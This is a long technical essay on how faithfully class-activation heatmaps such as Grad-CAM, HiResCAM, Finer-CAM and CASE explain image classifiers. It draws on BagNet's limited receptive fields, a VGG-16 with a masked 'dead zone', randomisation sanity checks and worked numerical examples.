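Brendel and Bethge (2019) describe BagNet in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. The network scores each small patch of a photograph separately and averages the scores, so it cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. Knowing this lets us check whether its heatmaps give the right impression. That is harder with an ordinary ResNet-50, because nobody knows exactly how much it depends on the arrangement of an object's parts.

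### How it works

Before deep learning, many image classifiers counted "visual words" (common types of local detail) and ignored where in the picture they occurred. This approach is called bag of features, after programs that sort documents by word counts. These classifiers had the right label among their top five guesses for up to 75% of ImageNet photographs.

BagNet combines this idea with learned features. It is a ResNet-50 in which filters 1 position wide replace most of the 3-wide ones. A 1-wide filter combines the feature maps at a single location without reaching its neighbours, so it doesn't enlarge the receptive field. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which uses BagNet-33 in a system for diagnosing a muscle disease, describes where 3-wide filters remain: one near the start and one in the first block of each of the four stages. The first three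 stages also halve the grid, so the receptive field formula gives

$$r = 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 33$$

Without the last 3-wide filter, the patch width is 17 pixels, and without the last two it is 9. The two smaller versions, BagNet-17 and BagNet-9, use these patch sizes.

BagNet processes the whole image, but its small receptive fields make this equivalent to splitting the image into patches, as Brendel and Bethge explain in their code repository, *bag of local features models*. The patches overlap, with neighbours starting 8 pixels apart. For each patch, the network computes 2,048 numbers, and a linear layer converts them into a score for every class. The image's score for each class is the average of that class's scores over all patches.

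The table shows how often each version labels ImageNet photographs correctly. The five-guess figures for BagNet come from Brendel and Bethge, and the one-guess figures from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. The ResNet-50 figures come from Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*. (Bum Jun Kim is neither of the Kims mentioned earlier.)

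| Network | Patch, as a share of a 224-pixel photograph | Right on first guess | Right within five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.2% | 41.38% | no figure in the text |
| BagNet-17 | 0.6% | 55.08% | 80.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 61.28% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | 76.13% | 92.86% |

With patches of 17×17 pixels, BagNet matches the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012. All these scores are low by current standards, but BagNet still labels most ImageNet photographs correctly without using the overall layout of anything in them.

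### An exact list of votes

BagNet ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so its class map is a CAM whose cells add up to the class score. Brendel and Bethge object that in CAM's original networks each cell depends on the whole image, which leaves its relation to the pixels unclear. But each cell in BagNet-33 depends on only one square of 33 by 33 pixels, so the map shows exactly how much each square contributes to the class score.

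If BagNet-33's map for "tiger cat" covered an entire cat, this would mean only that many patches, containing fur, a claw or the edge of an ear, had each added evidence for "tiger cat". Rearranging those patches would leave the score unchanged. In Brendel and Bethge's example, a picture with five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. The network can use layout only within a patch, such as the position of a pupil in an eye.

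In another experiment, they replaced each patch's score with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below. The score for a class is then roughly the share of the picture that its map marks, so the network chooses the class whose map covers the most area. It still uses no information about how distant parts are arranged. At some thresholds, BagNet-33's five-guess accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 per cent of the original.

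### What BagNet's heatmaps look like

Brendel and Bethge show heatmaps for ten randomly chosen test images. They say that most of the evidence lies around the shapes of objects, such as a crib or paddles, or on telling details, such as the glowing borders of a pumpkin. Eyes and legs are important on animals, while the forest behind a deer contributes almost nothing. These maps are fairly concentrated, and the paper doesn't measure how much of each object they cover, so we can't tell from it how often a purely local network produces an evenly coloured animal. If BagNet did produce one, it would mean that small patches all over the animal had each provided evidence for the class separately.

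BagNet-33's maps also show that heat along an outline is not evidence that a network uses the outline as a whole. The network's evidence gathers around the shapes of objects, although it scores each patch separately and cannot process any stretch of outline longer than a patch. This weakens a common inference. Mishra and colleagues took heatmaps that included outlines as a sign of attention to overall shape, and Lu and colleagues saw a more human-like strategy in evidence distributed over the shape.

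Since every vote belongs to one patch, Brendel and Bethge could look up the patches with the most evidence for each class. BagNet identifies book jackets mainly by the text on them, so it confuses them with T-shirts and websites. It recognises flamingos by their beaks, so it confuses them with storks. For the tench, a large fish, the patches with the most evidence often show fingers against a greenish background, because people like to hold the fish up for the camera. Because BagNet's receptive fields are small, the patch showing the hand must have been enough to produce that vote, whereas a heatmap alone would show only that the hand mattered.

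### Comparing BagNet with ordinary networks

Brendel and Bethge argue that many ordinary networks use a similar strategy, at least in part. To test this, they wanted to scramble photographs while keeping the local features intact. This is difficult because cutting a photograph into pieces and shuffling them changes every patch that straddles a cut. In the shuffles that Burgert and colleagues used, about 44% of BagNet-33's patches would lie within a single piece with nine pieces, and only about 3% with 36. Even a network with no access to the overall layout could therefore lose a lot of accuracy on such images.

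Brendel and Bethge instead scrambled images with a texture synthesis algorithm, which generates a new image that matches the original in certain statistics of a network's feature maps but not in layout. VGG-16 labelled 90.1% of the original images correctly and 79.4% of the scrambled ones. Brendel and Bethge write that scrambling makes the task much harder for people, but they give no figure. The algorithm was developed with features from a VGG network, so its images may be unusually easy for VGG-16. It also fails for ResNet and DenseNet, so the result is little evidence about those networks.

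Their masking test covers more architectures. They divided each image into squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, which masks about a quarter of the image. They did this one square at a time and then for all the squares at once. If $S(x)$ is the class score of image $x$ and $\delta_i$ is the change made by masking square $i$, a network that only adds up local votes satisfies

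$$S(x) - S\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(S(x) - S(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

as long as the masked squares are far enough apart. The loss from masking them all equals the sum of the separate losses. For other networks, Brendel and Bethge measured how closely the two sides correlated. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

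A high correlation is weaker evidence than equality because it doesn't rule out interactions between parts. The toy network that multiplied its ear total by its paw total needs both parts, so masking the ear, the paw, or both removes the entire score. The joint loss is therefore always half the sum of the separate losses, which gives a correlation of 1 across many images. The test can still reveal some interactions, as it did in the deeper networks.

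Brendel and Bethge also used BagNet's heatmaps to choose which parts of an image to hide from other networks. They masked the 100 highest-ranked squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of a photograph. With BagNet-17's heatmaps, this cut ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class to 0.263. Of the four methods that computed heatmaps from ResNet-50 itself, the best, DeepLIFT, cut it to 0.379. Grad-CAM was not one of the four. The test shows that the regions important to BagNet are also important to ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 may combine the evidence from those regions differently. It scores higher than the BagNets on anagram images, where the BagNets are near chance.

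### A small hot spot can depend on the whole object

With a deep network, a reader can make the opposite mistake and take a small hot spot for a small feature. ResNet-50's theoretical field of 483 pixels is so wide that even the final cell in the top left corner takes in the whole photograph. In deeper versions the field is wider still, at 1,027 pixels for 101 layers and 1,507 for 152, according to *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. (Kim and colleagues give 427 pixels for ResNet-50 because they used an implementation that differs in some details.)

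The effective receptive field, the region with real influence, is much smaller than the theoretical one. In a network that Luo and colleagues trained to label the parts of street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but the effective field was only about 100 pixels wide before training and 150 after. In their CIFAR-10 classifier, the theoretical field was 74 pixels wide, but the effective field didn't fill the images, which were only 32 pixels wide.

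Even so, the effective field can be far larger than the spot on the heatmap. Kim and colleagues measured it for the final-layer cell at the centre of the grid in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, using 224-pixel photographs of birds. Influence fell off roughly as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 62 to 65 pixels. If we assume the curve is exact, the 32-pixel square under the cell accounts for only about 5% of the photograph's influence on it, and a 127-pixel square for about 55%. Most of the value of a red cell over a cat's ear may therefore come from the head, neck and shoulders. These figures are averages over many photographs and all feature maps, and they measure sensitivity to small changes, so a particular cell may depend on a much smaller area.

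Adding layers barely widens the effective field. In Kim and colleagues' measurements, the 152-layer ResNet had a slightly narrower bell curve than the 50-layer one, despite its far larger theoretical field. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports a similar pattern on images 1,024 pixels wide. Half of the influence on a central cell came from 3.2% of the image in a 101-layer ResNet and from 3.9% in a 152-layer one. In a network with filters up to 31 positions wide, that half came from 43.2% of the image. But 3.2% of an image that size is still a square 183 pixels wide, which would fill most of an ordinary 224-pixel photograph.

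### Why width and scale are independent

The width of a heatmap can vary independently of the size of the features behind it because the class score depends only on the sum of the cells. Suppose a purely local network gives the four cells covering a cat the values 3, 1, 1 and 1. A second network has a receptive field large enough to compute the same four values, put their sum in the top left cell and leave the others at zero, so its map is 6, 0, 0 and 0. The two networks give the same score for every photograph, including those with parts deleted or rearranged, but the first map covers the whole cat and the second marks only one corner.

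A network might also detect a large feature, such as the layout of the entire cat, and put the result in one cell or copy it into all four. Large and small features can therefore each produce either a wide or a narrow map. Trained networks probably don't move their evidence around so freely, since influence is strongest near the centre of each cell's receptive field. But inferring the size of the features from a heatmap still requires knowing the receptive fields, and in a deep network these give only an upper limit on that size.

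### Limiting the receptive field by design

One way to settle whether a network uses whole objects or local patches is to build it with small enough receptive fields. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to classifiers that explain their answers by matching parts of a photograph to stored examples, such as the head of a blue jay. The usual software marks the matched part by drawing a box around the hottest 5% of the heatmap. But in most of these networks, every heatmap cell depends on every pixel, so the matched "part" may be the entire photograph.

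Carmichael and colleagues limited the network's receptive fields and drew each match over the pixels that could have influenced it. They then tested the heatmaps by starting from random pixels and restoring the photograph in the order given by each heatmap. In a network whose cells depended on 9.69% of the photograph on average, the match regained its original score after 13.0% of the pixels were restored with their heatmap. With the usual enlarged heatmap, which had left out many pixels that mattered, it took 84.1%.

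Smaller fields cost some accuracy. These are four of their results for naming bird species:

| Average share of the photograph that a cell depends on | Correct species |
|---|---|
| 8.31% | 72.9% |
| 15.7% | 76.4% |
| 52.5% | 79.8% |
| 100% | 81.8% |

The networks with larger fields also tend to have more layers, so field size may not explain the whole difference. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy doesn't closely follow field size among ResNets. On ImageNet, BagNet-33's top-1 accuracy is about 15 percentage points lower than ResNet-50's, and its top-5 accuracy is about 5 points lower. It is also slower, processing 155 images per second compared with ResNet-50's 570, because it shrinks the grid less.

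The trade can make sense in medicine, where the evidence is sometimes a small lesion. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) reports that, on photographs of the retina, the regions a BagNet-based model highlighted contained lesions more often than those a ResNet-based model highlighted. In tests that removed highlighted patches, the BagNet version's map did best for detecting diabetic eye disease, but the ResNet version's did better for grading macular degeneration. Both models also use attention, which can carry information between distant cells, so the 33-pixel guarantee probably no longer holds strictly. The muscle disease system pairs BagNet-33 with a second branch that extracts global features. This may recover some context that small patches lack, but the guarantee no longer applies to the combined answer.

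Restricting the receptive field only helps people who can choose the network before training it. People studying a ResNet-50 already in use have to alter the photographs to find out how large its features are.

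## Heatmaps that cover regions which do not decide the answer

Grad-CAM can highlight parts of a photograph that have no effect on the network's output. It can also highlight parts that raise the winning class's score but raise the runner-up's score just as much. In both cases, the heatmap covers more of the object than the answer depends on. Even when a wide heatmap marks the right places, it may not show how the network combines them.

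### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a classifier whose output provably cannot depend on the bottom of the photograph. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which leaves feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. The next layer is fully connected, so it has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map. They set the weights for the bottom nine rows to zero and kept them there during training, so only the top five rows can affect the output.

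Nine rows out of 14 make up 64% of the grid, but a much smaller share of the photograph has no effect on the network's output. By the receptive field formula, each cell of these feature maps can respond to an area 196 pixels wide. The centre of the fifth row is about 72 pixels from the top, so its cells reach down to pixel row 170. Changing the 54 pixel rows below that, which are 24% of a 224-pixel photograph, would not change any class score.

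The masked network still classifies images reasonably well. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 87.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask. Its first prediction was correct for 66.5%, compared with 71.5% without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop in accuracy is small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle.

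They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each showing two animals of the same kind, one above the other. For STACK-MIX, they took the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph and the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. These pictures have a visible seam, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to make photographs of one animal stacked on top of another. They cropped the results so that the lower animal was mostly in the dead zone.

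For each picture, they drew a heatmap for the class that the network predicted and measured how much of it lay in the dead zone. If $H$ is the heatmap after enlargement to 224 by 224 pixels, the measure is

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert H_{\text{rows }171\text{–}224} \rVert_2}{\lVert H \rVert_2}$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared values. The correct result is zero. An even colouring of the whole picture would give 49%, the square root of 24%. These are the averages, in per cent:

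| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Grad-CAM's figure is a little under half of what an evenly coloured heatmap would produce. These pictures make the error likely because each has a second animal of the right kind in the region the network can't use, so the figure would probably be lower on ordinary photographs. But someone looking at one of these maps would see heat on both animals and conclude that the network had used both.

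Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler network with one layer of filters, one pooling step and one linear layer. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the linear layer doesn't use the lower half of the grid. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is above zero wherever the picture isn't black, including in the lower half, and its guaranteed minimum is higher for brighter patches.

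The theorem is a weaker result than it may sound. With random weights, the weighted sum at an unseen cell is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM sets the negative sums to zero, so the average over many random networks must be positive. The theorem therefore shows that Grad-CAM does not prevent colour in the unseen half, but it doesn't predict how much colour a trained network's map will have there, for which the experiment is better evidence.

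### One weight for a whole feature map

The error comes from the step that gives each feature map a single weight. Suppose one feature map responds to fur and has two cells, with a value of 2 at the top and 4 at the bottom. The next layer multiplies the top cell by 1 and the bottom cell by 0, so the class score is 2 and all of it comes from the top. The two gradients are 1 and 0, and their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by this average:

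$$0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The hottest cell in the heatmap does not affect the network's answer. The feature map got its weight because of the fur at the top, but Grad-CAM applied that weight to the whole map, including the fur at the bottom.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM set each weight without using gradients. Score-CAM masks the photograph with a feature map and measures how the network's output changes, while Ablation-CAM removes the feature map and measures the change. Both make the same error as Grad-CAM because they still give each feature map a single weight.

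Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, had already identified this problem. Their remedy was HiResCAM, the method from the seal study that multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \, A^k_{ij}$$

In the example, this gives 1 × 2 = 2 for the top cell and 0 × 4 = 0 for the bottom one, which are their exact contributions to the score.

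Averaging can also hide evidence against a class. Suppose the top cell holds 1 and has a weight of 3, while the bottom cell holds 2 and has a weight of −1. The top cell adds 3 to the score and the bottom cell subtracts 2. Grad-CAM uses the average weight, 1, for both cells, so it shows 1 and 2, and the bottom cell looks like the strongest evidence for the class even though it lowered the score. HiResCAM gives 3 and −2, and the display step then removes the negative value.

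Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM heatmaps always show which regions contribute to the class score when a network's last feature maps feed directly into one fully connected layer. In such a network, the class score is a sum of weights times cell values, plus a bias, and the gradient at each cell is its weight. The HiResCAM cells therefore add up to the class score minus the bias, as CAM's cells do for a pooled network. The proof doesn't apply when there are more layers after the feature maps, and Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method with such a guarantee for every network. A 2026 review, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, still lists this as an open problem. It concludes that no single weighting rule combines guaranteed faithfulness with high resolution, little computation and use on any model.

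The proof doesn't cover the masked VGG, because that network has three fully connected layers. HiResCAM still scores 0.0 there because it multiplies each cell's activation by its gradient, which is zero for any cell with no connection to the output.

But HiResCAM's map of the masked network is blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the picture, although only 24% of the picture has no effect on the output. The pixels in rows 89 to 170 can affect the output through the receptive fields of cells higher up, and the usual enlargement of the grid doesn't account for this. The map therefore shows the correct cells but covers too few pixels. The table also understates Grad-CAM's error, because the measure doesn't count any heat in rows 89 to 170 as an error, even though that heat also comes from cells the classifier doesn't use.

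### Less faithful maps that fit the object better

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC photographs, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without average pooling. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 250 pairs of heatmaps from the ResNet, without saying which method had made which, and asked which highlight was bigger. For dogs, the workers chose Grad-CAM 71% of the time and HiResCAM 14% of the time. They chose Grad-CAM more often than HiResCAM in 16 of the 20 categories. The clearest exception was potted plants, where they chose Grad-CAM 22% of the time and HiResCAM 68%. In one example, Grad-CAM marked only the plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the picture.

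The workers also judged Grad-CAM's maps to be more focused on the object in most categories, and measurements against the objects' true outlines support this. With the best threshold for each method and category, Grad-CAM's overlap with the object was 31.8% on the ResNet, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. The gap was smaller on the DenseNet, at 29.4% for Grad-CAM and 28.9% for HiResCAM.

For these networks, HiResCAM is an exact breakdown of the class score and Grad-CAM isn't, so choosing the method whose heat better fits the object would mean choosing the less faithful one. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with the object should never be used to test an explanation. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks rather than the train. Grad-CAM's averaging step seems to improve the fit because it spreads heat over everything that a feature map responds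 to, which often includes more of the same animal. A reader could therefore conclude that a network used a dog's whole body when the averaging step had spread the heat across it.

Grad-CAM's errors can also make a network look worse than it is. Draelos and Carin show cases from chest CT scans in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall when the network had predicted a lung abnormality. HiResCAM, applied to the same network and the same scan, highlighted the lungs. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM map might have rejected a network that was using the right region.

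### When the two methods agree

Grad-CAM does not have this problem at the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. HiResCAM, CAM and Grad-CAM all give the same map there, up to a constant. Draelos and Carin name ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as examples of such networks. Because the maps match, they had to remove the pooling from their test networks so that the methods could give different results.

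Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree even if several layers follow the pooling step. Those layers receive only the mean of each feature map, and adding 1 to any cell of a map changes its mean by the same amount. The gradients are therefore equal across each map, so Grad-CAM's averaging doesn't change them.

*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) reports such agreement in practice. The study turned malware files into pictures, classified them with MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices, and found a "striking" similarity between the two methods' maps. It attributes the similarity to the small final grid of 7 by 7 cells, but a small grid isn't enough to make the maps agree. The grid in the fur example has only two cells, and its maps disagree completely. Pooling is a more likely explanation, since MobileNetV2 normally ends with it.

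The criticism doesn't apply to Lu and colleagues' maps, because they came from the last layer of a ResNet-50. It does apply to the VGG-16 network that distinguished doctors from nurses, because that network has fully connected layers. Its heatmaps could in principle have marked faces that it didn't use, which makes the retraining experiment more important. The criticism also applies to any network if someone draws the map from an earlier layer.

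### Passing the randomisation checks

Grad-CAM has a good reputation partly because it passed a well-known test that other methods failed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a heatmap meant to explain a trained network should change if what the network has learned is destroyed. In their first check, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

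Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM images hardly changed when the network's weights were randomised. Their pictures of a bird still looked like a bird, much as the output of an edge detector would, even though an edge detector has no training. This raises doubts about the tests in which Selvaraju and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge networks by their visualisations, because the workers were looking at these two kinds of picture.

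Grad-CAM's maps changed in both checks, so Adebayo and colleagues count it as passing. But when measured by SSIM, an index of visual similarity, Grad-CAM's maps for the Inception v3 network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods.

The checks can only reject a method. They test whether a map depends on the weights, so passing them doesn't show that the map highlights the right places. In the fur example, replacing the trained weights of 1 and 0 with, say, −2 and 1 changes their average from 0.5 to −0.5. Every cell of the Grad-CAM map turns negative and the display goes blank. Grad-CAM therefore passes the check, even though the hottest cell of the original map was in a region the network wasn't using. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also note that Grad-CAM passes these checks, yet it coloured their dead zone.

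### Evidence that two classes share

Even a heatmap that breaks down the class score exactly can cover regions that don't decide the answer, because the answer depends on which class scores highest and the heatmap describes only one class's score.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, illustrate this with two blue birds, the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, which differ mainly in the colour of their wings. On a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak, Grad-CAM mostly marks the body. It gives nearly the same map when the software asks for the evidence for "Grandala". To put simple numbers on this, suppose that the body adds 5 to both scores and the wing adds 1 to one of them:

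| | Body | Wing | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Grosbeak | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Grandala | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After division by the maximum, the map for "Blue Grosbeak" has a value of 1 at the body and 0.2 at the wing, and the map for "Grandala" has 1 at the body and 0 at the wing. Both maps correctly show that most of the class's score comes from the body. But the body contributes equally to both scores, so it has no influence on the choice between the classes, and the difference comes from the wing alone. If these are the only two classes, the softmax gives "Blue Grosbeak" a probability of 73%. Removing the wing's contribution lowers this to 50%, while removing the body's contribution from both scores leaves it at 73%.

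The body can still matter when the network compares the bird with other classes. If a third class, "pelican", gets a score of 3 from the water in the background, the network gives "Blue Grosbeak" 71% and "pelican" 4%. Without the body's contribution, "pelican" wins with 84%. So the body rules out the pelican, and the wing determines which blue bird the network chooses. To say which region decided the answer, one must also name the alternative answer.

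Zhang and colleagues build this into the method. Instead of explaining the score of class $c$, Finer-CAM explains the difference between that score and a fraction $\gamma$ of the score of a similar class $d$. Because gradients of a difference subtract, the weight of feature map $k$ becomes

$$\alpha^{c,d}_k = \alpha^c_k - \gamma \, \alpha^d_k$$

Zhang and colleagues find similar classes without using images, by comparing the weights that the final linear layer uses for each class. Classes with similar weights rely on similar features. By default, they set $\gamma$ to 0.6 and average over the three most similar classes.

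If the body and the wing each have their own feature map, setting $\gamma$ to 1 leaves 0 for the body and 1 for the wing. The default of 0.6 leaves 5 − 3 = 2 for the body and 1 for the wing, so the body is still hotter, though by much less than before. With $\gamma$ at 0, Finer-CAM is ordinary Grad-CAM, and Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a coarse map that covers the whole object. Raising $\gamma$ narrows the map to details. Changing $\gamma$ does not change the network or the photograph, so a map of the whole bird and a map of one wing can both describe the network correctly.

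The detail that Finer-CAM marks also depends on which class it compares against. For an Andean Siskin, a yellow bird, Grad-CAM marks the neck and chest. When Finer-CAM compares the siskin with its three most similar classes one at a time, it marks the wing, the head and the back. Together these regions cover much of the bird, but each comes from a separate comparison.

### How much the comparison helps

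To test whether the new maps find more decisive regions, Zhang and colleagues blanked out the hottest 5% of pixels and recorded what they call the relative drop:

$$\text{RD} = (p_c - p_c^{*}) - (p_d - p_d^{*})$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_d$ are the probabilities of the true class and its closest rival, and the stars mark the values after blanking. If the true class falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while the rival rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the relative drop is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The paper also reports a standard deletion score, which tracks only the true class's probability as more of the picture is removed. A lower deletion score is better. The network was a vision transformer from CLIP with a linear classifier on top.

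| Photographs | Relative drop, Grad-CAM | Relative drop, Finer-CAM | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

The relative drop rises by about a tenth on all three collections, while the deletion score hardly changes. We would expect both results if Finer-CAM shifts some heat from regions the classes share to regions that distinguish them. The gain is less impressive than it looks in the pictures, especially since, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, comparing the true class with the second guess directly optimises the relative drop.

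According to the supplement to *Finer-CAM*, the gain mostly holds with another network, DINOv2, and on photographs of fish and aircraft. One exception was Birds-525, where adding the comparison to Score-CAM lowered the relative drop from 0.042 to 0.036. Finer-CAM also helps little when the network predicts the wrong label, or when no other class looks much like the true one.

### Two classes, one heatmap

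The near-identical maps for two blue birds might be peculiar to closely related species. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, checked whether general-purpose classifiers also produce similar maps for different classes. For each photograph that a network labelled correctly, they drew one heatmap for its first guess and one for its second, then measured how much the hottest 5% of pixels in each overlapped. A heatmap method failed the test if they couldn't show that the typical overlap was below 50%.

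Grad-CAM failed on three of four networks trained on ImageNet. On ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the p-value was 1, which in a one-sided test like this means the overlap was typically above half. On ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, it was 0.87. Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet-201, with a p-value below 0.0001.

Grad-CAM's pass on DenseNet depended on the choice of layer. Williamson and colleagues had drawn those heatmaps from the network's last convolution. When they used the final normalisation layer, just before the pooling, Grad-CAM failed on DenseNet too, again with a p-value of 1. They suggest that the last convolution works better because fewer than 20 of its feature maps are active for a typical class, and those are specific to the class. A simpler reason for the low number is that, in the standard DenseNet-201, this convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that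 the classifier reads, and the rest come from earlier layers. Grad-CAM therefore passed with heatmaps that show a small part of the evidence and failed with heatmaps that show nearly all of it.

The test compares where the heatmaps peak, not how much of the image they cover. On a 7 by 7 grid, the hottest 5% of the image is two or three cells, so a high overlap means that the heatmaps for the first and second guesses peak in the same place.

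Williamson and colleagues treat this as a failure of the heatmap. It may be, but the blue birds show that a correct heatmap can also fail the test. Grad-CAM's positive cells are exact at the last layer of a ResNet-50, so a large overlap there means that the network's evidence for both classes is in the same place. This is unsurprising when a photograph shows one object and the second guess is a similar-looking class. When the classes belong to different objects, Grad-CAM can separate them well, as it did with the boxer and the tiger cat in one photograph.

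CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues propose, goes further than Finer-CAM in removing what classes share. It takes the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target and averages their gradients. It then removes from the target's gradient everything that points in the same direction as this average:

$$g^{\perp} = g - \frac{\langle g, \bar g \rangle}{\lVert \bar g \rVert^2} \, \bar g$$

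Here $g$ is the target's gradient, $\bar g$ is the average gradient for the confused classes, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If the body and wing cells both hold the value 1, the Blue Grosbeak's gradient is (5, 1) and the Grandala's is (5, 0). The fraction is 25/25 = 1, so CASE subtracts (5, 0) and keeps (0, 1), which is only the wing.

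CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks, which was likely from the start because it deletes shared evidence by design. Williamson and colleagues got a more informative result by blanking out the hottest 5% of pixels and measuring the fall in the network's confidence. On ResNet-50, the average fall was 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM. On VGG-19, it was 0.132 with CASE and 0.133 with Grad-CAM. Neither difference was statistically significant, and on VGG-19 two other methods, LayerCAM and Score-CAM, found regions whose removal lowered confidence significantly more than removing CASE's. The regions that distinguish a class from its rivals are evidently not always the ones whose removal lowers its probability most. On a photograph of a blue bird, blanking the body may lower the probability more than blanking the wing, because classes that aren't blue birds then become plausible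 too.

### Checks for pathology slides

In medicine, it can be costly to mistake a plausible heatmap for a correct one. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, reviewed over 100 studies in which networks analyse images of tissue, and found that researchers mostly judge heatmaps by eye. For anyone who uses Grad-CAM on such images, they recommend the following:

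- Report which layer the map comes from.
- Randomise the weights or the labels and confirm that the map changes.
- Remove or restore the highlighted regions and measure whether the network's confidence follows.
- Compare the map with regions that pathologists have marked.
- Check that the map stays stable across scanners, stains and hospitals.

To remove a region in the third step, Innani and colleagues prefer blurring it, changing its stain colour, or filling it with neighbouring tissue rather than covering it with a blank square. They also recommend publishing at least one gradient-based map and one from a method that alters the image, and describing where the two disagree.

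These steps differ a lot in what they would catch. Reporting the layer would have shown why DenseNet did well in the overlap test. The masked VGG's heatmaps would have passed the randomisation check. They might also have passed the comparison with experts, because the heat in the dead zone often fell on an animal of the right kind, which an expert asked to mark the animals would also have marked. The removal test would have caught the error, because covering the dead zone leaves every score unchanged.

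Evidence shared between classes is harder to detect with this list. Suppose a network grades a prostate tumour as Gleason 4 and the heatmap covers all the glandular tissue, most of which would support Gleason 3 equally well. Masking that tissue might lower the probability of Gleason 4, and a pathologist would agree that the tissue is relevant, so the map would pass these checks. Finding what separates the two grades requires recording the probability of Gleason 3 during the same removal test, as Zhang and colleagues did for bird classes. The list for Grad-CAM doesn't include this step, but elsewhere in the review Innani and colleagues recommend a related test for borderline cases, in which one searches for the smallest change to the image that would flip the prediction.

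## Deleting patches to see whether parts are used together

As the ear and paw example showed, deleting part of an image can distinguish networks whose Grad-CAM maps look the same. It can also reveal a third way of combining parts, in which any one part is enough. Suppose a network has a single feature map, with activations of 1.1 at an animal's head, 1 at its body and 1 at its legs. Three versions of the network compute the class score from these values differently. One adds them up, one takes three times their product, and one takes three times the largest.

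Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by its average gradient. Under the adding rule, every gradient is 1. Under the product rule, the gradients are 3, 3.3 and 3.3, for an average of 3.2. Under the maximum rule, the gradient is 3 at the head and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 1. The resulting maps are (1.1, 1, 1), (3.52, 3.2, 3.2) and (1.1, 1, 1), and they become identical when each is divided by its maximum. This always happens with only one feature map, because the division cancels any positive weight.

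| Rule for the class score | Heatmap | Score, intact | Score, head deleted | Score, only the head left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum | 1, 0.91, 0.91 | 3.1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 3 × product | 1, 0.91, 0.91 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 × maximum | 1, 0.91, 0.91 | 3.3 | 3 | 3.3 |

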